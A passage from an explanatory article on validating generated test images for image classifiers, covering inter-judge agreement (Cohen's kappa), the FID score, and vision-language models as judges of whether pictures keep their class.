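Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if people gave each answer as often as they actually did, but at random. In Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet test, both people judged 64 of the 80 pictures valid, both judged 6 invalid, and they disagreed on 10. P_o is therefore 70 / 80, or 0.875. Since 86% of the answers were "valid", P_e is about 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76, and κ is about 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.61 for handwritten digits and 0.33 for house numbers, which are small and often blurred. The judges of HyNeA's pictures scored 0.336 on a different question.

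Low agreement can mean that the judges were careless or that the pictures were ambiguous. Attention checks help exclude careless judges, and most of these studies used them. To detect ambiguity, a tester can include unaltered photographs and see whether people agree more on those. When a picture is ambiguous, it may be most accurate to record that people were divided and not count the classifier's answer as right or wrong.

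### Programs as judges

For datasets without human ratings, Weissl and colleagues measured realism automatically with the FID score. A network converts the generated pictures and real ones into lists of features, and the score measures how far apart the two sets are. When they varied HyNeA's learning rate on ImageNet, the FID score and people's realism ratings ranked the settings similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This makes FID useful for choosing a learning rate. But it scores a whole set of pictures at once, so it can't identify the bad ones. A set of realistic stingrays could also score well even if the seeds were electric rays.

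Vision-language models can answer the questions that people were asked, including whether a picture still shows a particular class, and SafeFix already uses them this way. Their results on real photographs suggest that they can help but shouldn't make the final decision. GPT-4o was less accurate on ImageNet than a network trained for the task, but its answers led annotators to revise some of the new labels.

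A test of such a judge should report the share of bad pictures it rejects separately from the share of good ones it accepts, as the results for DAIV and SelfOracle show. The test also needs enough bad pictures. Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet set has only six that both people rejected, and a judge that caught all six could still miss up to 39% of such pictures in general, by the same reasoning that gave 14% for the pizzas. A judge for label preservation would need its own examples, such as pictures in which a hen has become a convincing cock.
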